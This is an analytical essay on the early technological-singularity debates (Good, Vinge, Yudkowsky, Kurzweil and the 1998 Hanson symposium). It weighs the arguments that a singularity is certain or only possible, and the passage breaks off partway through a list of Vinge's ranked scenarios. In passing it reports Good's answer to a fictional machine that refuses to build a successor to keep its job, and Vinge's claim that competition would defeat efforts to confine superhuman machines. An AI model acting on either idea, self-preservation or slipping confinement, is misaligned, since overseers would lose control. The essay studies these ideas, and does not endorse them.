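# Certain event or open possibility: probability and commitment in the early singularity debates

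## What "singularity" meant and how the debate ran

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which people create minds more intelligent than their own, making the course of history much harder to foresee from then on. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Between 1965 and about 2008, a small group of mathematicians, economists, programmers and futurists argued over whether such an event was coming, how sure anyone could be of it, and whether it was an event to forecast or a project to carry out.

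In the summer of 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected short comments on Vinge's idea. One came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a teenage programmer, who asked whether the Singularity will really happen and answered in one word, "Yes". Another came from Damien Sullivan, who had first posted his piece to an email list as a reply to Yudkowsky. Sullivan granted that a singularity was possible but did not believe it "inevitable, or entirely likely".

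The very high probability and the middling one are not quite for the same event. Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as runaway positive feedback, in which intelligence builds greater intelligence. Sullivan's doubt was about a world in which beings who think a thousand times faster than people "arise and swamp us all". Most of his comment criticized a different idea, that superhuman minds would have thoughts no human could ever follow, for which he had seen no basis except faith.

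### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word entered the subject secondhand, through the mathematician John von Neumann. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that after von Neumann died, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the journal of the American Mathematical Society. In it, Ulam paraphrased a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam's recollection of that one conversation is the only record, and it doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge later remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

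The idea of an "intelligence explosion" came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He did not use the word "singularity".

Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in 1983, in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* that compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole. His concern at that stage was partly about writing fiction. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* reproduces an early statement in which he complained that nobody could realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future any more, and that a writer who set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he developed the complaint into a thesis in a paper for a symposium co-sponsored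 by NASA's Lewis Research Center. The paper named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. Artificial intelligence was only one of the four, so an estimate of the overall probability would need to include the other three.

The paper spread online, and many of its keenest readers were Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology) with a magazine and a busy email list. Some of them called themselves "Singularitarians". The word at first meant people who believed in the concept, but Yudkowsky later redefined it to mean people who work to bring a singularity about.

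Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the term to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He based his case on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, an exponential trend in technology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he takes this trend to prove that the Singularity is inevitable and close. Vinge had considered the arrival of a new kind of mind essential, while Kurzweil treated it as one part of a longer trend.

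### One word, several claims

SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graphed equation veers off toward infinity and stops giving meaningful results. Vinge wanted only the breakdown, not the infinity. In his reply to the 1998 comments, he repeated that nothing had to become infinite, and he conceded to Peter McCluskey, one of the commentators, that the hint of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. His conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), described the mathematical sense as a place where "some regularity property is lost". For example, 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from above, while |*x*|, the size of *x* without its sign, stays finite at zero but has a corner there, where its graph has no slope. Vinge's singularity is closer to the corner, so an argument that no physical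 quantity can grow forever may be a good one, but it does not refute his concept.

Vinge reduced his claim to two statements. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that such intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. These statements are much milder than his 1993 paper, which described science-fiction writers running into an opaque wall across the future. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) found the milder wording hard to object to and turned to the speed of the change, which he now considered the central issue.

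Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, thought that writers on the subject had been using one name for at least three separate claims, and he gave each its own label:

- *Verticality*: at some point technological development becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: people create artificial minds that surpass human ones.
- *Unpredictability*: beyond some point we can know next to nothing about the future, however hard we try.

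Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked what we should say if Verticality and Superintelligence turned out true and Unpredictability false. Has there then been no singularity, or has there been one about which Vinge was partly wrong? He called this a purely verbal question and still wanted an answer, since without one people would talk past each other. (He doubted Unpredictability himself. It is a very strong claim, and anyone who accepted it would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well.)

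In reply, Vinge called Verticality only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity": superintelligence would probably come, and the world would absorb it over years or decades. Vinge expected a much faster change, but he counted More's scenario as a singularity too, calling it a soft takeoff. If that scenario had come about, the two men would have disagreed about whether a singularity had occurred.

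Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and another of the commentators, had already tried to sort the usages into three types, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on to the symposium. In the Transcension, people augment themselves or copy their minds into computers, and so become something wholly different and unknowable. The Inflexion Point is when the curve of progress, after its steepest climb, begins to level off. The Prediction Horizon is the date after which we can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. A person can accept one of these ideas and doubt another. Someone who thinks that every growth curve eventually bends should be nearly certain of an Inflexion Point, and may doubt the Transcension for the same reason.

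On some readings, the singularity has already happened. Alexander Chislenko, who preferred the term "Concept Horizon", tied it to the observer and thought that most people had passed theirs, since the world already changed in ways they could not follow. In an email list post that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include in their selection, Sullivan argued that large firms already accomplish what no single mind can grasp, so that as far as superhuman accomplishments go "the Singularity happened already". He also thought a singularity less than entirely likely, but the two claims are compatible because he was using the word in different senses. More recently, in July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity, and described it as part of one exponential curve with no single decisive tipping point. His statement can fit Kurzweil's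 sense of the word, but in Vinge's sense it is true only if superhuman intelligence already exists.

Later attempts to sort out the meanings of "singularity" have mostly added to the list. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed equations of economic growth. His outline for a later essay, *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), distinguishes accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon, among other meanings, and names proponents of several of them. Yudkowsky distinguished three schools, which LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, lists as Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). He also argued in 2007 that the schools support one another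 less than their followers suppose. Kurzweil extends his trend lines past the arrival of superhuman minds and reads dates off them, which is impossible if Vinge is right that the future beyond that point can't be predicted.

### The symposium of 1998

Hanson noticed early that conversations about the singularity ranged widely and, as he wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, rarely stayed on any one topic long enough to examine it critically. He therefore designed the symposium so that everyone would discuss the concept of Vinge, whose name was associated with the word.

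Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list on 17 August, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, that he had invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen sent comments, including Hanson himself, and Vinge answered them one by one. Two weeks of open debate on the list followed, starting on 6 September. *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson's announcement of the debate, said that Vinge and the commentators would receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. Vinge had warned that his teaching might make his replies slow and brief.

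Hanson's invitation list included Good himself, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but none of them wrote a comment. The thirteen people who did were three novelists, a few young academics, and a large contingent from the Extropian circle. Nearly all of them had thought about the subject before and cared about it, so the 1998 comments are not a survey of expert opinion. Their arguments are still unusually well matched to one another, because everyone was at least supposed to be answering the same paper.

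By 11 September, in the posts that Finney and colleagues selected, Hanson was complaining that many people preferred to discuss their own concept of a singularity. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in the thread *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*. Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's concept precisely to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Yudkowsky replied that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". Both positions make sense. Hanson wanted to test Vinge's argument, which could fail even if its conclusion was true, while Yudkowsky wanted to know what was going to happen, and for that it hardly mattered what Vinge had meant.

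Five days later Hanson gave up. Vinge had restated his two points, added that they left the form of the posthuman world entirely open, and offered a range of scenarios that sometimes conflicted. Hanson concluded that Vinge meant little more by the word than that big changes will come once there are superhumans. Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast those changes would come were not part of the concept. Hanson's complaint was fair, because Vinge's definition left out the parts of his view that most people found exciting, so a critic could refute those parts without refuting the singularity.

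A shorter version of the symposium later appeared in print as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*. A library record for the chapter lists eight authors, and neither Yudkowsky nor Sullivan is among them.

### Credences, conditions and four questions

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose that Anna has planned a picnic for Saturday. Her credence that it will rain is 0.3. If it rains, she thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she will call the picnic off, and if it stays dry, a 0.05 chance, since someone might fall ill. Her overall credence that there will be no picnic is then

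0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275.

Her friend Ben has seen a worse forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.7. He agrees with her about everything else, so his final figure, 0.575, differs from hers only because of the weather. If they compared only their final figures, they might think they disagreed about how easily Anna gives up on picnics.

Much of what people wrote about the singularity was conditional. Vinge's first point holds only if technical progress continues. Near his "Yes," Yudkowsky wrote that some intelligent races destroy themselves first, for example by nuclear war or runaway nanotechnology, and that this is the only way to avoid a Singularity. If we take this exception seriously, he was nearly certain only that a singularity would happen if humanity survived. The probability he gave to a singularity happening at all could then be no higher than the probability he gave to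 survival plus the probability he gave to a singularity coming before the disaster. He gave no number for either.

Bostrom's three claims show how much the definition of "singularity" alone can change the probability someone gives it. To use invented numbers, someone might assign a probability of 0.8 to Superintelligence, 0.4 to Verticality and 0.1 to Unpredictability. If a singularity is just the creation of superintelligence, her probability for it is 0.8. If it requires all three claims to be true, her probability can be at most 0.1, because a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part. Two people with exactly her beliefs could therefore disagree about how probable a singularity is, and evidence about computers would not resolve the disagreement, because they differ only over the definition.

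Even with the definition settled, four questions remain, and the debaters often answered one when the topic was another.

*Does it happen at all?* Human-level machine intelligence may prove impossible, or too hard, or civilization may collapse before anyone gets there.

A person can be sure that the singularity will happen and have no idea of the date. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know when it would happen.

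One question was how fast the transition to superintelligence would be. A hard takeoff would take hours to months, and a soft takeoff years to decades. Max More pointed out that this involves estimating two intervals: the time from human-level machines to much smarter ones, and the time from those machines to a changed world. He expected both to be long but did not doubt that human-level AI would come.

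Whether anyone can prevent the Singularity is easy to confuse with whether it will happen. Within a few paragraphs of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that "maybe it won't happen at all" and that if the Singularity can happen, it will. These claims are consistent because the "maybe" is about whether the Singularity is possible. The second claim is that if it is possible, it will almost certainly happen, since no government could hold the technology back. Someone who accepts this may be just as unsure that the Singularity will happen, but all of her doubt is now about whether it is possible.

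Such sentences are hard to translate into numbers. In the same paper Vinge wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". Some people are surprised when a one-in-four chance comes up, others only at one in fifty, so his confidence in the window might have been 0.75 or 0.98. It is also unclear whether the sentence covers the case in which the event never occurs. If it does not, a reader has to multiply the probability of the window, given that the event happens, by the probability that it happens at all. If these were 0.9 and 0.7, the result would be 0.63. Good's phrase "more probable than not" must mean more than one half, but 0.51 and 0.95 satisfy it equally well. The description that Vinge accepted in 1998, "one of the more likely scenarios", does not set even that minimum, because if there are ten scenarios, one of them can be among the more likely at 0.15.

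## The case that a singularity is nearly certain

People have used four main arguments to conclude that a singularity is nearly certain. The oldest is Good's, and the others came from Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described one claim as "more probable than not" in the last pages, but used the much stronger word "unquestionably" about a different claim near the start. Hanson quoted both in a 1998 epigraph with only an ellipsis between them, so they read like one confident forecast.

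### Good's two claims

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument from there is short, and with one step filled in it goes like this:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer of machines than any person.
3. If people designed the first one, it can design something better than the best they could manage, which was itself.
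4. Its successor is a better designer still, and can do the same again.

Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument doesn't depend on how the machine works, who builds it or when. Good also answered an objection from a science-fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

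Part of the certainty comes from the definition, since a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person already exceeds human intelligence before it designs anything. An intelligence explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, the second 150, the third 175, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its maker, as Good's four steps require, but none ever reaches 200. Hanson and More later doubted that the gains would stay large enough.

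Good was also more careful about the step just before the explosion. The engineer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be poor value, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that many times the cost would probably buy the equivalent of a human baby, and that a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton, whom people could then educate and ask for a better design. Alan Turing had been more cautious about this whole part of the argument. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes him as saying in 1951 that it was only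 "probable" that thinking machines would soon outstrip us.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely to arrive before 2000 than after. He presented this as his own opinion and added that any conclusions about such machines had to be opinions at that date. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, and thought that successful teamwork between people and machines would by then encourage large grants. Because the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, he thought the machine would probably need an enormous number of parallel parts. These engineering remarks are sensible, but they don't establish that the machine was more likely to arrive before 2000 than after. Good offered no blueprint and wrote that the field was still in its early stages.

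Good probably chose his words carefully, because he was a Bayesian statistician, someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. Gizmodo reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability, since no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. By the same rule, nobody should give a claim about the world a probability of exactly one. It seems best to read "unquestionably" as Good's view of what follows from his definition, and "more probable than not" as his credence about the world.

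He did not think that the case for building the machine depended on a high probability. Good took an estimate of what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, 100,000 million pounds, and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of one keynes to build it. At those prices the project is worth funding if its chance of success is one in a billion. (He did admit that the sign of the value was uncertain, since the machine might make the human race redundant.)

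Good's conditional claim is about what would happen after someone built the machine. It implies little about how fast the transition would be, because he never said how long the explosion would take. His opinion about the twentieth century is about whether and when the machine will be built, and it is a much weaker claim.

### Vinge's argument from competition

Good did not ask whether people might decide against building the machine. In 1993, Vinge argued that such a decision would make no difference. He reasoned that every advance in automation gives an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage to whoever adopts it, so a country that outlaws the advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He therefore thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

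The argument is strongest when the advances are small, because an army or a company then only has to choose a somewhat better machine each year. Nobody has to decide to create a superhuman mind, and there is no obvious year in which to stop. Vinge applied the same reasoning to Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. He replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, and that competition would favor the more dangerous model.

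This is a good argument against a ban by one country. It is less convincing against an agreement whose members can inspect one another, especially if the last steps need equipment too large to hide. Vinge did not discuss inspection. He also showed at most that a ban would eventually fail, and a ban that failed after forty years would still matter a great deal to anyone trying to predict when the singularity would happen.

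The larger problem is the step from "nobody can prevent it" to "it will happen". Nobody could enforce a ban on perpetual-motion machines either, since anyone with a garage can try to build one, and the inventor of a working machine would become very rich. Yet no one will succeed, because such a machine is impossible. Competition guarantees many attempts to build superhuman intelligence, but they will lead to a singularity only if superhuman intelligence is possible and within the builders' reach. Even if nobody can deliberately prevent a singularity, a war could end the attempts by accident.

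Vinge had this condition in mind when he wrote that the Singularity will happen if it *can*. A few paragraphs later, he summed up his argument without the "if", calling the Singularity's coming "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and the possibilities inherent in technology. A reader who sees only the summary could easily think Vinge had also argued that superhuman intelligence is possible, but he assumes this in the paragraph on competition.

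His main support for the possibility was the number of routes. Vinge said that having several ways to superhuman intelligence was another reason for confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of his four routes has a 0.4 chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.87.

But Vinge also said that the first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, while the biological one does not. If those three succeed or fail together, there are in effect only two routes, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is still higher than the 0.4 for a single route.

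Vinge also used hardware to predict when the singularity would happen, basing his forecast largely on what he called the "amazingly steady curve" of improvement in computers over several decades. The journalist Charles Platt had teased him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave a window of specific years, from 2005 to 2030.

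Vinge's window for the singularity is close to a hardware estimate in the same paper. In August 1992 the company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most of the participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away, which means between 2002 and 2032. Vinge expected the software to be tricky and to take much trial and error, so that machines would wake up only after their hardware had passed the brain by a substantial margin. The singularity should then come later than the hardware, yet the two windows are almost the same. He may have expected one of the other routes to arrive first, since he thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than pure AI.

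The argument from competition is about whether anyone can prevent the Singularity, and the hardware trend is used to estimate when it would come. Whether it would happen at all remained partly open, and Vinge himself had doubts.

### Yudkowsky's other civilizations

Yudkowsky's comment for the 1998 symposium went further, claiming that intelligent species everywhere pass through savagery, civilization and science and then into Singularity, unless they destroy themselves first. This happens even though most members of most species don't believe it will happen to them. He wrote that one species in a thousand can hold out for a long time between the first superhuman minds and the final runaway, and that humanity is not such a species. He called these statements "facts", but noted that he used the word because English has no single word for "informed guess" or "most probable analysis".

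We can put the idea behind this in a stronger form, with no aliens in it. A technological civilization is in an unstable position. Each year it might create superintelligence, and each year it might destroy itself. Neither event can be undone, and as long as neither has happened the civilization has to face both chances again. Suppose that the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent and the yearly chance of destruction is 0.5 percent. The probability that a civilization has met neither fate after 300 years is

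0.985^300 ≈ 0.01.

One of the two outcomes is therefore nearly certain. But the probability that it is the singularity is 0.01 / 0.015, or about two thirds, however long we wait. To argue that the singularity itself is nearly certain, Yudkowsky would have to show that it is far more likely than destruction in a given year. He made no such comparison, although he took destruction seriously, writing that any deliberate attempt to hold out would raise the probability of "another dead world".

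The argument also depends on the yearly chances staying up. If the combined yearly chance starts at 1.5 percent and halves every ten years, perhaps because research gets harder while governments get more careful, the civilization has about a 74 percent chance of never meeting either fate. A permanent middle state is then the most likely outcome.

The claim that a singularity "happens to everyone" covers other civilizations, so the best evidence on it would be a counterexample, an old and technically advanced society without superhuman minds. Yudkowsky could still put a single such case down to the one in a thousand he allows as exceptions. Ruins on many planets would show that destruction usually comes first, while traces of superintelligence on many planets would support him. Astronomers have found none of these.

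The silence is also evidence, and it doesn't obviously favor Yudkowsky. Bostrom, in the same symposium, predicted that a superintelligence would begin to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If he was right, and if singularities happen "all the time", as Yudkowsky wrote, it is strange that we see nothing. Perhaps technological species are very rare, in which case singularities do not happen all the time. Vinge had suggested that other civilizations are too weird for us to interact with, and Bostrom disagreed. The silence fits several combinations of these views about equally well, so we can't infer from it what fraction of civilizations reach a singularity. We can study only our own civilization's history in detail, and we don't yet know whether it will reach one.

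Yudkowsky believed that intelligence and competition lead to a singularity on Earth, and he assumed that the same causes work in other civilizations. Those civilizations therefore only illustrate his conclusion, and it would be circular to use their fate as evidence for ours.

He argued separately that people can build the necessary AI, which helps to fill the gap in Vinge's argument. "We can cheat," he wrote. The first program only has to be good enough to improve itself, and may be far below human level. If programmers get stuck, they can copy from DNA or watch how a brain develops, and if ordinary matter somehow isn't enough, they can build the machine out of human neurons. If unmodified people are not clever enough, enhanced people might be. This is a respectable case for human-level machines, because human brains show that matter can think at that level, but nothing in nature shows the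 same for minds far above it.

Yudkowsky's argument is about whether the singularity will happen and whether anyone can avoid it. His progression of species through stages has no dates, so someone who accepted all of it could expect the singularity next year or in three centuries.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Only Kurzweil claimed to read the date off a graph. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology is an evolutionary process in which each stage provides the tools for the next, so progress speeds up. Each method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it reaches its limits, and a new method then takes over. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and its overall curve had continued through all four changes. He expected Moore's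 law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He supported the law with a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *aW*) and that computers help to produce more knowledge at a rate proportional to their power (d*W*/d*t* = *bV*). Together these give

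d*W*/d*t* = *abW*,

whose solution is exponential growth. If the amount of money that people spend on computing also grows exponentially, the rate of growth itself rises, and the result is what he called double exponential growth.

The model's result depends almost entirely on its first assumption. If each advance requires more knowledge than the last, so that power grows only with the square root of knowledge, then computing power per dollar rises in a straight line under constant spending. Kurzweil considered his own assumption conservative, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. The model can't show which assumption is right, because the difficulty of invention is one of its inputs, so the evidence has to come from the history of computers.

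Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 could buy, using 49 famous calculators and computers. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Other cases seemed to show that people underestimate exponential growth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalled that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and did not believe that anyone could finish the rest in fifteen years. The work would have taken ten thousand years at a constant speed, but it takes fourteen if the speed doubles every year, and the project finished slightly early.

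To get a date he needed a target. His estimate for the brain was 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to his data on computing machines gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in the year 2000, which is about 23 doublings short of the capacity of a human brain. He estimated that $1,000 would buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of the whole human race around 2049.

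He correctly pointed out that these dates hardly change if his estimate of the brain's capacity is wrong. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than he supposed, the first date on his curve moves from 2023 to about 2032. The dates are much more sensitive to the doubling time. If the speed had doubled every two years from 2000 onward, $1,000 would not buy the capacity of a brain until about 2046.

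Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware alone does not make a thinking machine. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain, using scanners whose resolution would also improve exponentially. He thought both the hardware and the software would be in place by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly claimed that an AI will by then be able to do everything a human being can.

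Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from a different calculation, in his 2005 book. He estimated that by the middle of the 2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10^35 calculations per second annually. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each come to 10^26. Kurzweil therefore dated the Singularity to when the machines built in a single year would have a billion times the capacity of all living people.

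Kurzweil did not explain why the ratio should be a billion. A million would also be enough for a profound transformation, and at one doubling a year it would be reached ten years earlier. By his own forecasts, a singularity in Vinge's sense should come soon after 2029, when he expected machines to reach the human level. He thought they would go straight past it because they could copy what they had learned from one to another and would think much faster than people.

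### Wars, depressions and the smooth curve

Kurzweil wrote that every point on his curves stands for "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that such chaotic processes produced smooth trends. Both world wars and the Great Depression fall within the period of his chart, but he still found a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950. He also argued that the crash of internet companies after 2000 had affected only share prices, while the number of people who used the internet and shopped on it kept growing smoothly through boom and bust. He has compared technology to a gas, in which no one can predict the path of a single molecule but the behavior of the whole is predictable.

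This comparison is weaker than it looks. The behavior of a gas is predictable because its molecules move largely independently, so their irregularities cancel out. But a war affects all the inventors in a country at once. A doubling time averaged over forty years can also hide a long interruption. If progress had stopped for five of those years and speed had doubled every 2.6 years during the rest, the average would still be about three years.

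The wars on the chart may even have pushed the curve upward. Kurzweil's account of the trend includes a British codebreaking machine that was built because of a war. Governments at war paid for computers and did not destroy the ability to make them. Kurzweil's record therefore shows that computing can survive wars like those of the twentieth century, but not what would happen after a war that wrecked the few factories able to make advanced chips. The record also comes entirely from a century that civilization survived, so we can use the curve at most to predict what will happen if civilization survives the next one.

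Four times, a new computing method had arrived in time to replace the old one, which is some reason to expect a fifth replacement but doesn't guarantee it. Sandberg had already imagined a delay in 1998. If chips stopped shrinking in about 2020 and the technology to replace them was not ready until 2030, the industry might spend those ten years lowering its expectations and writing more efficient software, or moving to large numbers of parallel processors. By 2030, there might be no one left to continue the old trend.

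### Which curve, and whose milestones

Some critics think that exponential growth on this scale is absurd in itself. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, argues that it is unsustainable in practice. He takes up Kurzweil's statement that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the rate of 2000, in the next fourteen years, then the same amount in only seven, and follows the series onward. If each period really were half as long as the one before, the total would be

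14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years,

and the world would have made an infinite amount of progress by 2028. But Kurzweil's stated law does not imply this. He said that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and on that assumption the successive periods last about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They get shorter without ever adding up to a finite limit. Progress is enormous and always finite, as Kurzweil insisted. He also had a reply to the general complaint that growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. Kurzweil calculated that computing would not come near the physical limits of matter and energy in this century.

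Alexander Chislenko's objection in the 1998 symposium was better, although he made it before Kurzweil's essay appeared. He wrote that people first tracked population growth until it slowed, then energy consumption, which also slowed, and then the expansion into space. By 1998 they were tracking computer memory and speed. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. In his view, we always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the most exciting. All of history then seems to lead up to that curve, and we forget that we recently felt the same about another one.

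Kurzweil's S-curves answer part of this. He measured the same thing, calculations per dollar, across a century and five kinds of machine, rather than switching from one exciting quantity to another as each leveled off. Chislenko's pattern also rests on only three finished cases, too few to show that the fourth curve was about to peak. But the S-curves don't answer Chislenko's second point. If we can now model the intelligence of a small insect, he wrote, then a million times more memory and speed will give us "a lot of very fast insects". Someone still has to find the better design, and Kurzweil's answer was to copy the brain. His date for human-level AI therefore depends on the progress of brain science as much as on the price of computing.

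The objection has more force against another of Kurzweil's charts, in which he did change what he was counting, from cells to brains to inventions. In the 2005 book, he plotted the great events of evolution and technology from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that runs down toward the present. Life took two billion years to produce complex cells, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer.

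The biologist PZ Myers complained in 2009 that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's 2005 book already contained a second chart, which plotted important events from fifteen lists compiled by other people, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. These events were more scattered but followed the same line, which is a fair answer to the charge that he had picked events to suit himself.

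A second criticism is that a chart of this type tends to produce a straight line whatever the facts are. The next event on a list always falls between the last one and today, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the time since it. People who compile such lists also usually remember recent history in more detail than ancient history. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the personal computer appeared a little under thirty years before the book came out. In both cases, the gap before the next event is about half the time elapsed. A list whose gaps shrink in this proportion gives a straight line pointing at the present, and someone in 1500 could have drawn one that pointed at 1500. Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists does not answer this criticism, because the people who compiled them all lived at about the same time as he did and so would share the bias.

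Theodore Modis, a physicist who had compiled similar milestones and whose data Kurzweil used, accepted that change had been speeding up for a very long time. But he thought an S-curve fitted the data too, with the present close to its steepest point, and he expected the pace of change to start falling.

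## The case that it is one possible future among several

In his 1993 essay, just before arguing that nobody could prevent the Singularity, Vinge asked what symptoms people should expect to see if it never came. He mentioned arguments against thinking machines by the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, which he called widely respected, but he gave more space to a doubt about hardware. At the 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might be ten billion times too weak.

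A ten-billion-fold gap would not rule out a singularity by itself, since computers would close it in fifty years at one doubling every eighteen months (about 33 doublings). Vinge's "never" also depended on hardware progress stalling. If machines remain too weak to think, they can't take over the increasingly complicated work of designing chips, and human designers eventually can't keep up. In that case, he wrote, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would own some very powerful machines but be unable to push them further, and nothing would ever "wake up". The period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Stent had named superhuman intelligence as a development that would upset his prediction.

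Vinge also listed symptoms of the opposite future. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, a new idea seemed to need decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 it seemed to need about eighteen months. (He admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.)

Others have often reported Vinge's view without the alternative. Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, write that a merger of people and machines will come "no later than 2030, according to Vinge". An archived copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* gives his prediction as "some time before 2030". Both turn a remark about what would surprise him into a deadline.

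### A ranking without numbers

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which people use for planning without asserting that it will happen. When Bostrom described the singularity in 1998 as just one possible scenario, Vinge replied that this was "really how I like to look at it", but added that he thought it one of the more likely ones. He told the novelist David Brin that he didn't know what the future held, but that playing with plausible scenarios was fun and could suggest symptoms to watch for and safer strategies. He also warned readers that his replies were not consistent with one another, which he considered natural for scenarios.

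On 15 September 1998, during the open debate on the Extropians list, he went further and put his scenarios in order. Hanson forwarded the message the next day. Vinge called betting "really foolish now", gave the time of his judgment to the second, and listed these possibilities from most to least probable:

1. a very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution;
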